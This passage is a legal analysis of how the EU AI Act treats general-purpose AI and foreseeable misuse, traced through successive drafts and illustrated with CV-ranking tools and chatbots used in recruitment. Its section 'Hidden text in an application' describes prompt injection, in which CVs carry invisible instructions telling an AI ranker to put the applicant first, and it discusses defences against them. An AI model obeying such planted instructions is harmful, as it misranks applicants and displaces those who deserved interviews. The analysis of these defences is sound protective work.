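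Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2021. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an Article 52a to clarify that general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended ...". Supplying or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, listed speech recognition, translation and question answering as examples of what such systems do. The exclusion follows from the purpose test, because if duties depend on a product's purpose, the maker of a product without one has no duties.

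Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. It did exclude the systems themselves, but Article 52a also passed the duties to anyone who marketed a general-purpose system under their own name for a high-risk purpose, built one into a high-risk system, or used one for a high-risk purpose. Each would have counted as the system's provider. The employer with the chatbot would therefore have become a provider, which closed the gap in the Commission's proposal. However, the employer would have had to document and test a system that only the laboratory understood, and Article 52a did not oblige the laboratory to help.

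The French presidency reversed this approach in May 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, with the stated aim of sharing responsibility more fairly along the supply chain. A general-purpose system that *may* be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data quality and technical documentation, but not human oversight or automatic logging. The system's provider would be responsible for meeting them, unless it was a small or medium-sized company. The provider would also have to give companies that built high-risk products on its system the information they needed to comply.

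The Council of the European Union kept this structure in its negotiating position, the *General approach* (2022), which ministers adopted on 6 December. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text unanimously on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version extended the duties to all the high-risk requirements, but postponed them until the Commission had adapted the requirements to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission would have had 18 months after the Act's entry into force to do so.

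The Council had to change the purpose test substantially to apply it to general-purpose systems. Article 4b(6) of its text told providers of these systems to read any reference to the intended purpose as a reference to "possible use" as a high-risk system or component. Article 9 required a provider to identify the risks most likely to arise "in view of the intended purpose". Together, these provisions would have required a laboratory to consider its chatbot's risks in recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the other uses in Annex III, whether or not it wanted customers in those fields.

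The Council did not yet separate models from systems. Article 4a applied the duties even if the provider supplied its "system" as a pre-trained model for someone else to fine-tune (train further for a particular task). The laboratory would have had the same duties whether it offered a finished chatbot or only the model behind it.

### The good-faith exemption

Under Article 4c, the laboratory could avoid these Article 4b duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was not justified if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that discovered misuse, or heard of it from others, also had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it. Here the Council tightened the French draft, which had required such measures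 only when there were statistically significant trends of misuse.

The laboratory's terms of service might forbid every high-risk use. For a program that only transcribes speech, such a ban might be both honest and effective. It is harder to accept for a chatbot with millions of users, because the laboratory must expect some managers to paste CVs into it. If authorities read "may be misused" literally, the threshold is so low that the maker of a popular chatbot could never rely on the exemption. If they read it generously, one sentence in the terms would release the laboratory from Article 4b, and most laboratories would presumably add it. The Council's text gave no way to choose between these readings, and the 2026 dispute over the draft high-risk guidelines concerns much the same problem.

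The Council's version of Article 9 deleted the step at which providers of high-risk systems would have evaluated the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The final Act restored it. Under the Council's position, a general-purpose provider could lose its exemption because of possible misuse, even though the risk assessment for an ordinary high-risk system no longer mentioned misuse.

Industry groups objected to the whole approach. BusinessEurope argued that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted a law meant to regulate according to risk, and would cut Europe off from systems that use such AI in high-risk areas. It asked for an impact assessment first. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, criticised the Council for leaving the content of the duties to the Commission. The criticism was fair because a company reading Article 4b in December 2022 could tell that it would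 have duties but could not estimate their cost.

### The academic debate after ChatGPT

Two papers from early 2023 set out the main positions. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that classifying AI by purpose does not fit generative AI, because a provider can classify its product only if it knows roughly where and how people will use it. The makers of ChatGPT did not build it for a particular context, so its users decide whether a use is high-risk, often long after release. Helberger and Diakopoulos also argued that such systems are so easy to use that an error can affect very large numbers of people. They proposed making general-purpose AI its own risk category, with duties suited to it, including regular monitoring for systemic risks.

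The Council's drafts support the first part of this argument. Within a year, the Council declared that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and then redefined intended purpose as possible use, which suggests that the ordinary test gave no usable answer for them. But Helberger and Diakopoulos showed only that the test leaves out products whose makers state no particular purpose. When a company sells a recruitment tool built on a language model, the test works as it always has, because the company has stated a purpose. A legislator can fill the gap without giving up the test elsewhere.

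In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted the law to focus on concrete high-risk applications and leave the pre-trained model largely alone. They argued that Article 4b would force developers to manage the risks of every conceivable high-risk use, most of which would never occur, and that it would also harm competition because only the largest companies could afford to comply. They placed the main duties on "deployers" and users. They used "deployer" to mean a company that adapts a model for a particular application, which under the Act would usually be the provider of the resulting system.

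Their point about cost is strong, although the Council's text was somewhat milder than they suggested. Article 9 covered only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate information, and the implementing act was meant to adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible. Their point about knowledge is stronger still. Whether a CV tool treats older applicants unfairly depends on the vacancy, the applicant pool and how the employer uses the ranking, none of which the laboratory knows when it trains the model.

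Duties on applications cannot address every risk, however. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, a small software company using the model may be unable to find the cause, let alone remove it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer partly accepted this and also proposed minimum standards for all large generative models, cooperation along the supply chain, and rules against discrimination that would apply to model developers. Their approach is harder to apply when there is no high-risk application. If a private person uses a chatbot to plan an attack, no company has adapted the model for that purpose, and the person is unlikely to carry out a risk assessment.

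The two proposals overlapped more than their conclusions suggest. Both placed some duties on the developer of a general model and applied the ordinary high-risk duties to specialised products. They differed on how much the developer should do about uses it had not chosen.

### Defining "general purpose"

Any special rule also needed a definition, and the Council's was very broad. It covered AI systems that providers intend to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition and translation. A program that only transcribes speech would arguably qualify, because people can use it in many settings. The definition also relied on the provider's intention, although these systems were a problem because what a provider intends is a poor guide to how they are used.

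Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that the Council's wording might even cover linear regression, a basic statistical method. They cited a survey in which 45% of European start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% were unsure. The survey recorded companies' views of their own products, so it does not show how an authority would have classified them. Still, a category that nearly half of start-ups expected to fall into did little to distinguish ChatGPT from other software.

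Uuk and his co-authors, two of whom worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for rules on general-purpose AI, compared the Council's definition with five alternatives. They found that all of them turned on how many different things a system can do, and they considered four ways of testing for this:

- **Quantity:** counting the distinct tasks that a system can perform, using an official list. Regulators would have to keep the list up to date, and developers might design their products to stay just below the limit.
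- **Performance:** asking how well the system performs those tasks. A simple autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but the report would be poor. Regulators would need to choose suitable benchmarks and decide what score is good enough.
- **Adaptability:** asking how easily the system takes on new tasks. The game AI Dungeon restricted GPT-3 to fantasy role-play, yet players could get it to do other things with the right prompts.
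- **Emergence:** asking whether new abilities appear as developers make a system larger. This is hard to use in advance, since even the developer may not know what a model can do until someone tries the right input.

The AI Dungeon example shows a difficulty with basing a law on intended purpose. The game's makers sincerely intended a narrow use, as they had stated, but anyone who looked for the model's general abilities could still use them. This supports the case for imposing some duties at the level of the model, because a company cannot always confine a model to the purpose of its product.

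The legislators included both quantity and performance in the final definition, which refers to a model that can "competently" perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They set no minimum number of tasks and no required score.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

The separation of models from systems seems to have come from Parliament. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), an April draft apparently by Parliament's negotiators, still defined a "foundational model" as an AI *system* trained on broad data at scale. The version that Parliament adopted, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, used almost the same wording but defined a foundation model as an AI *model*. The April draft also defined "large training runs" by the computing resources they require, an early sign of the threshold that legislators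 later chose.

According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its record of the vote, members adopted their amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new Article 28b applied before a foundation model reached the market, whether the developer offered it alone or inside a product. The developer would have to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
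- use only training data subject to suitable checks, including for bias
- have the model evaluated for performance, safety and cybersecurity
- give companies that built on the model the documentation they needed for their own compliance
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

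In the running example, the laboratory would have had these duties even if its terms of service had excluded high-risk uses. The software company would still have been the provider of the CV tool, but it would have had a right to information about the model. This dealt with the problem that the Commission's proposal had created for companies building on other people's models.

Article 28b also had weaknesses. It would have required developers to foresee risks to democracy and the environment without knowing what anyone would build with their models, which is close to the burden that Hacker, Engel and Mauer had criticised in Article 4b. The duties were also the same for every foundation model, however weak or little used. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI complained that the draft definition covered narrow models for weather forecasting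 and content moderation. As a developer of generative models, Stability AI had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but independent critics had made a similar complaint about the Council's definition.

The Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union later compared the two positions in a note, *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It observed that the Council and Parliament had the same concerns but had focused on different parts of the supply chain.

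### The objection of November 2023 and the December deal

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how AI systems are used and that the law should not regulate the technology itself. Developers would follow mandatory codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young company that developed language models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both governments worried about whether these companies could compete with American laboratories.

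The paper took the principle behind Hacker, Engel and Mauer's position further than they had, since they wanted binding minimum standards for models. It also left open what would happen if a developer ignored its code of conduct, apart from possible sanctions later. Its description of the Act's existing logic was only half right, because product-safety law regulates products by use but also places duties on the manufacturer before any use takes place.

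The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November looks like an attempt to satisfy both sides. According to the note, it contained "only very limited obligations" for models and left the details to codes of practice. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, mainly to document and evaluate their models and to respect copyright. Only providers of models with systemic risk would have more, and a model would fall into that class because of its capabilities or reach.

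The draft also explains why capability replaced purpose, describing the most capable models as ones whose outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release". If nobody can say at release what people will do with a model, its intended purpose is a poor guide to its dangers. Its capabilities at least limit what those dangers could be, and the developer can measure those capabilities, though imperfectly.

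The presidency chose computing power as a rough indicator of high-impact capabilities, which a model would be presumed to have if its training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had lowered the threshold to 10^25, so that smaller training runs would also count. Its classification rule no longer included a separate presumption for models with at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

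The negotiators also rewrote the definition of systemic risk between the two drafts. The new version referred to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and a proposed recital mentioned "conditions of misuse" as one influence on such risks. Foreseeability thus returned in the rules on models, where it concerned a model's effects on society, regardless of any stated purpose. The draft still mentioned the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy, but only as items the developer had to record in its technical documentation.

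The negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The deal was a compromise. Parliament secured binding duties for models. For most providers, these now amount to documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. The three governments failed to keep binding rules out, but the heavier duties applied only to the most capable models, and codes of practice would supply much of the detail.

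### What the deal left out

The November draft had also set duties for general-purpose AI *systems* in its Article Z. These would have applied to a product such as the laboratory's chatbot if deployers could use it directly for at least one high-risk purpose. The provider would have had to state those high-risk uses in the instructions and make the system comply with an adapted version of the high-risk requirements.

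In a footnote, the presidency said it expected providers who wanted to exclude high-risk uses to tell deployers about the limits and to provide "proper technical means" of preventing such uses, for example by making the system refuse certain prompts. This would have been a considerable change from the good-faith exemption of 2022. The laboratory could not have avoided its duties just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, and would have had to train or program the chatbot to decline when an employer asked it to rank applicants. Machinery law has a similar order of preference, in that a manufacturer may not rely on a warning if a guard is possible.

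Such a block would have been hard to build. A manager can ask the chatbot to compare several "profiles" without mentioning a job, and a filter strict enough to catch that request might also block an applicant's request for help improving a CV. But Article Z at least specified who had to try to build one.

The final Act has no equivalent of Article Z. The presidency had noted that it might merge Article Z into Article 28 (responsibilities along the supply chain), which became Article 25. Under Article 25 as adopted, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. This is much closer to the Slovenian text of 2021 than to Article Z. Article 25 does not require the original provider to prevent that change of purpose.

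Traces of the earlier drafts remain elsewhere in the Act. Recital 85 still calls on providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, repeats almost word for word the earlier description of systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. The duty originally attached to that description was dropped, and the description now determines when national authorities must work with the AI Office on a suspected breach. The one express duty for general-purpose systems concerns marking synthetic content. In the December draft, the negotiators had moved it from the rules on models to the transparency rules for systems.

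Supervision also remained contentious. The November draft put a new central office in charge of supervising models and left systems to national authorities, which is awkward when one company makes both. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) still listed the supervision of such companies as an open point in its negotiations on the AI Omnibus.

If an employer uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the Act imposes neither the Council's duty based on possible use nor the technical safeguards that the presidency proposed ten days before the deal.

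## A recruitment tool: the duties that follow from a stated purpose

The purpose test works best for a product like the software company's CV tool. Suppose the company sells it to employers as software that reads job applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 for fit with the vacancy, and ranks the applicants. In the instructions, the company tells recruiters to read every application themselves before rejecting anyone. The company has stated a purpose and conditions of use, and most of its duties under the AI Act follow from those statements.

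### Why the tool is high-risk

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", for example to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the intended purpose defined by the provider. The company must therefore classify the tool before it sells the first copy.

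The Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, to include systems that appreciably influence the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if they do not determine who gets the job. One of the draft's examples is almost identical to the CV tool. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, rankings such as a "top 5" and labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override the results, but the system is still high-risk because they use its rankings as a primary input.

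In the Commission's view, having a person always make the final decision does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, because human review does not change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If promising oversight were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could use that promise to avoid all the other duties.

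### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if its provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
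- prepare for an assessment.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Sorting applications by the school year applied for can be procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is a judgement. The employment examples in the draft show which uses the Commission thinks would meet the conditions.

| What the software does | Commission's draft view | Reason |
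|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' interview answers and ranks them | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | The recruiter has set the criteria |
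| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | Its choice affects who can succeed |
| Audits completed hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | It does not affect current applications |
| Advises an applicant on improving a CV | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The CV tool meets none of the four conditions, and its profiling of applicants would rule out the exemption anyway. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, so predicting how well an applicant would do the job counts. Simply classifying people by age or height does not necessarily count.

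The profiling rule also protects people other than applicants. In another of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions, which might qualify for exemption under the third condition. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so it does not qualify.

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. According to the Commission, the provider must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

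The Commission also rejects any separate assessment of whether a system is harmful. Even if the software company could prove that its rankings were fairer than those of human recruiters, the tool would still be high-risk. A system that meets one of the conditions and does no profiling is exempt even if some risk remains. This makes classification easier to predict, but evidence about a particular product's safety has little effect on it and matters instead under Article 9.

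### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
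3. Evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in the first step.

For the CV tool, the first step will mostly concern discrimination. A model trained on past hiring decisions may have learned to mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. It may infer age from a graduation date, or give a low score to a foreign degree because few appeared in its training data. If employers use the tool to recruit apprentices, the company must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm applicants under 18.

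The company then has to measure these risks. Article 9 requires tests before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Suppose the company runs the tool on 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women with comparable qualifications, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 210 women. The women's selection rate of 21% is 0.7 times the men's rate of 30%. Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The AI Act sets no such threshold, so the company has to choose and defend its own.

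Article 9(5) sets an order for reducing the risk, much like the order in machinery law. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the software company retrained the model without career breaks as an input and the ratio rose to 0.9, the company would still have to judge whether the remaining difference was acceptable, both on its own and together with the tool's other risks.

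The Act does not define "acceptable". The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) and preferred Parliament's version, which added a test of reasonableness. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the final text to a principle in safety engineering under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This reading is plausible, but it works better for injuries than for discrimination, because a court is unlikely to accept the expense of prevention as an excuse for unlawful discrimination.

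The provider also makes this judgement with little outside scrutiny before sale. The Act lets providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an authority might not examine the company's reasoning until employers are already using the tool.

#### Where misuse fits

Read literally, Article 9(2) requires the company to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to address them. The second of its four steps covers misuse, while the fourth requires measures only against risks identified in the first, which covers intended use.

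The rest of the Act makes that reading hard to defend. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2. The Act's recital on risk management, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, also describes mitigation in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A provider would be unwise to rely on the gap, although its lawyer might well cite it to contest a fine.

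Article 9(3) sets a clearer limit by requiring the provider to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, the software can't make a hiring decision fairer if the employer has already chosen a friend for the job and ignores the ranking. But the limit excludes less than it might seem to, because a provider can warn about almost any risk. How much it excludes depends largely on whether a warning would reasonably reduce the risk or only show that the provider had thought of it.

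Under Recital 65, the provider should not have to give the system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages it. The company could instead change the interface, block certain inputs or improve the instructions.

### Instructions and human oversight

Two of the other requirements also cover misuse. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also state the intended purpose, expected accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. An employer should therefore be able to read that the company tested the tool on applications for office jobs, and that its scores are less reliable for people with foreign degrees.

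The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

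Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that awareness is not enough, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions of its use. They want the technical standards to take account of research on the bias and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers.

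Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The experiment took place online and participants had no colleagues to answer to, so people in a real personnel department might behave differently. Still, it suggests that a person at the end of the process may pass on a biased ranking instead of correcting it.

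### A manager who follows the score

A manager receives 400 applications, invites the ten people with the highest scores and rejects everyone else without reading their CVs. This is misuse even though he uses the tool for recruitment, because a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider has specified, and the provider's instructions require a recruiter to read each application before rejecting it. The misuse is easy to foresee, since people buy such tools to avoid reading every CV.

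The answer would change if the company's website promised "from applications to interviews in one click". The company could not then easily argue that a recruiter's careful review was part of the intended purpose. Relying on the score alone would be close to the use the company had advertised, so the risk would belong in the first step of Article 9.

In either case, the company must consider the problem before selling the tool. A sentence in the manual would be a weak response when better design is feasible. The tool could show the evidence for each score, have the recruiter record an opinion before seeing the score, or block bulk rejections. The company could test whether these features lead recruiters to disagree with wrong scores.

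The employer has duties of its own as a deployer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* requires it to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists further duties, including assigning oversight to competent people, supporting them and monitoring the system. An employer that gives one manager an afternoon to review 400 applications has probably not provided that support. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

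A private employer does not usually have to carry out the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing lists public bodies and private providers of public services among those that must, so a city council using the same tool to recruit would have to carry out the assessment.

Data-protection law may also apply. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A recruitment score that a manager follows without question looks similar.

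### Choosing whom to dismiss

Another employer has to cut 20 jobs. It uploads the CVs of its current staff, enters their job descriptions and dismisses the 20 people with the lowest scores. The company sold the tool for choosing among applicants, so dismissal is outside the tool's intended purpose. Dismissal is also a separate high-risk use under point 4(b) of Annex III, which the Commission reads as covering redundancy and some decisions not to renew a fixed-term contract.

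It is less certain that this misuse is reasonably foreseeable. An employer already has its employees' CVs, and the tool would accept them without any technical change. A provider that talks to its customers would probably think of it, and once a customer has asked about it, the provider could hardly call it unforeseeable.

Using the tool for dismissals also carries a different danger from using it for recruitment. Someone who has spent 20 years with one employer may have a 20-year-old CV, and the tool would score that person low for reasons unrelated to their work. A test on job applicants would not reveal this. The company could restrict the tool to applications for an open vacancy and state in the instructions that it has never tested the scores on existing employees. It would not have to make the tool suitable for dismissals, because that would turn misuse into a second intended purpose.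 A brochure promising "better decisions about your workforce" could have the same effect, and the company would then have to test the tool for those uses before selling it.

The employer has breached its duty to follow the instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and a notice to job applicants would not meet that duty. Under Article 2(11), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states may keep or introduce rules that protect workers better. The Act's rule on changes of purpose would not make this employer a provider, because that rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

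### Hidden text in an application

An applicant might add a line to her CV, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to rank her first. A recruiter cannot see the line, but the tool's language model can read it and may follow the instruction. This technique, called prompt injection, is already common in recruitment. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI.

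Of the three, this fits the legal definition least well, even though it looks like the clearest misuse. The employer is using the tool for its intended purpose and has followed the instructions. The applicant has manipulated the input, but she is not a deployer and arguably does not "use" the system. aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the Act, interprets Article 9 more broadly, as requiring an assessment of use outside the intended purpose by a malicious actor. That interpretation would bring the applicant's manipulation under the second step.

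Hidden text is probably better seen as a risk of intended use than as misuse. An employer that ranks applications will receive some that contain it, just as it will receive some with spelling mistakes. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, supports this view because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. The classification matters because the company can rely on the recital that excuses it from giving its model extra training only if hidden text counts as misuse.

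The company should therefore test the tool with planted instructions before sale. It could have the tool read only the text visible on the page, or flag hidden text for a recruiter. Filters will miss some attacks, so the instructions for use should explain the remaining risk.

Article 26 requires less of the employer here than in the other two cases. The employer must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant, but it does not control what applicants write. An employer that notices several weak candidates at the top of the list should investigate, even if it cannot tell why they are there.

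When a trick succeeds, the applicant who should have ranked first loses an interview. This is unfair but not necessarily discrimination, so not every successful trick harms a fundamental right. Article 9 may therefore cover less of this problem than Article 15 does.

### How much misuse can a provider foresee?

Technical standards are meant to turn these broad duties into a procedure. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18228, a risk-management standard for Article 9. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, but only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*.

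In its 2023 request to the two bodies, the Commission asked for a continuous process aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues, explains that existing international guidance on AI risk was not enough because it mainly helps organisations protect their own objectives, whereas Article 9 concerns harm to other people.

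ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has a more developed approach to misuse. A manufacturer must document both the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse of its device, and identify the hazards linked to each. It must consider intentional and unintentional misuse, by lay users as well as professionals. Under this approach, the company behind the CV tool would list foreseeable misuses in writing, including those by hurried managers and by employers planning redundancies, with a response to each. The company would then have a method, but no way to determine when the list was long enough.

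Providers can always look for more risks, so they have to decide when to stop. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett identified this as a difficult trade-off and suggested that the effort should increase with the potential impact. Some lawyers prefer an economic test, under which a provider keeps searching until another round of testing would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. This test is attractive in theory, but nobody can calculate the benefit of finding a risk that nobody has thought of yet.

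Once an employer has used the tool for dismissals, hindsight will also make it easy for an authority to conclude that the company should have expected this. One proposed remedy is to examine how the company assessed possible misuse, much as courts in company law often examine how directors reached a decision and not how it turned out. This would protect a company that took care but still missed something, though it might also protect a careless company that kept good records.

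The data a provider collects after sale should reduce the guesswork. Accidents reveal misuse of machines, because an injured operator goes to hospital and someone inspects the press. With a recruitment tool, a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how it ranked her, and the employer often holds the records that might show a pattern. The provider will learn about the 20 dismissals only if someone tells it, and the employer that broke the instructions has little reason to do so.

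## A general chatbot used to screen job applicants: who becomes responsible

A warehouse company receives 60 applications for a job. The personnel manager has no recruitment software, so she pastes the CVs and the job description into the laboratory's general chatbot, asks for a ranking and invites the top eight to interview. The chatbot has done much the same work as the specialised CV tool, but nobody has tested its rankings for bias or written instructions for recruiters who use it.

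From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of any high-risk recruitment system to do both. If recruitment is part of the chatbot's intended purpose, the laboratory is the provider and the warehouse company is only a deployer. If recruitment is outside that purpose, Article 25 can make the warehouse company the provider, even though it did not build the system. The draft high-risk guidelines would treat recruitment as part of the intended purpose in some of these latter cases, making the laboratory the provider. The software industry objects to this change.

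### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations. The European Commission repeats them in paragraph 14 of its draft, as a warning to companies that might not think of themselves as providers:

- (a) they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
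- (b) they substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk
- (c) they change the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, which may be a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Point (a) would cover a recruitment agency that resells the CV tool under its own brand. Only this point expressly lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract. Point (b) could cover an employer that retrains the CV tool on its own past hiring decisions, if the tool's maker had not planned for this in its conformity assessment and the retraining affects the tool's compliance.

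Both of these points apply only to a system that is already high-risk. If the laboratory's chatbot is not high-risk, only point (c) can apply to the warehouse company. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use for the same reasons as with the CV tool. The manager did not alter the software, but point (c) refers only to a system's purpose and does not require a technical change.

It is less clear whether using a chatbot in a new way is enough to "modify" its purpose. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as what the provider has specified, and the manager's prompts cannot change that. Point (c) therefore makes sense only if customers can give a system a purpose of their own. The Slovenian draft of 2021 avoided this difficulty by covering anyone who *used* a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, but the final text does not contain that wording.

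The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other businesses. In its July reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), it argued that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes the system's purpose under point (c). The text offers some support for this broad reading, because Article 25(1) names deployers, who by definition use a system. But the reading would require a conformity assessment and technical documentation even from a small firm that used a chatbot once, for a single vacancy.

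That result is harsh but not absurd, since an applicant loses the same interview whether the company uses the chatbot once or every week. Still, a court would more easily find a new purpose if the company had made some decision about the chatbot, such as adopting a written procedure or setting up an assistant with saved instructions for ranking CVs. The legal position is most doubtful if the manager used a private account against company policy. The company could then argue that it gave the chatbot no purpose, though it would have to explain why it relied on the ranking.

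Whether point (c) applies also depends on what the manager asked the chatbot, because the point applies only if the system becomes high-risk under Article 6, which exempts minor tasks. If she had asked only for a list of applicants who state that they hold a forklift licence, that looks like a narrow procedural task, similar to checking a lawyer's bar membership, and it involves no judgement about anyone's likely performance. The chatbot would probably have stayed outside the high-risk class, and the company would have remained an ordinary deployer. If she had asked who seemed reliable, the chatbot would have had to evaluate the applicants.

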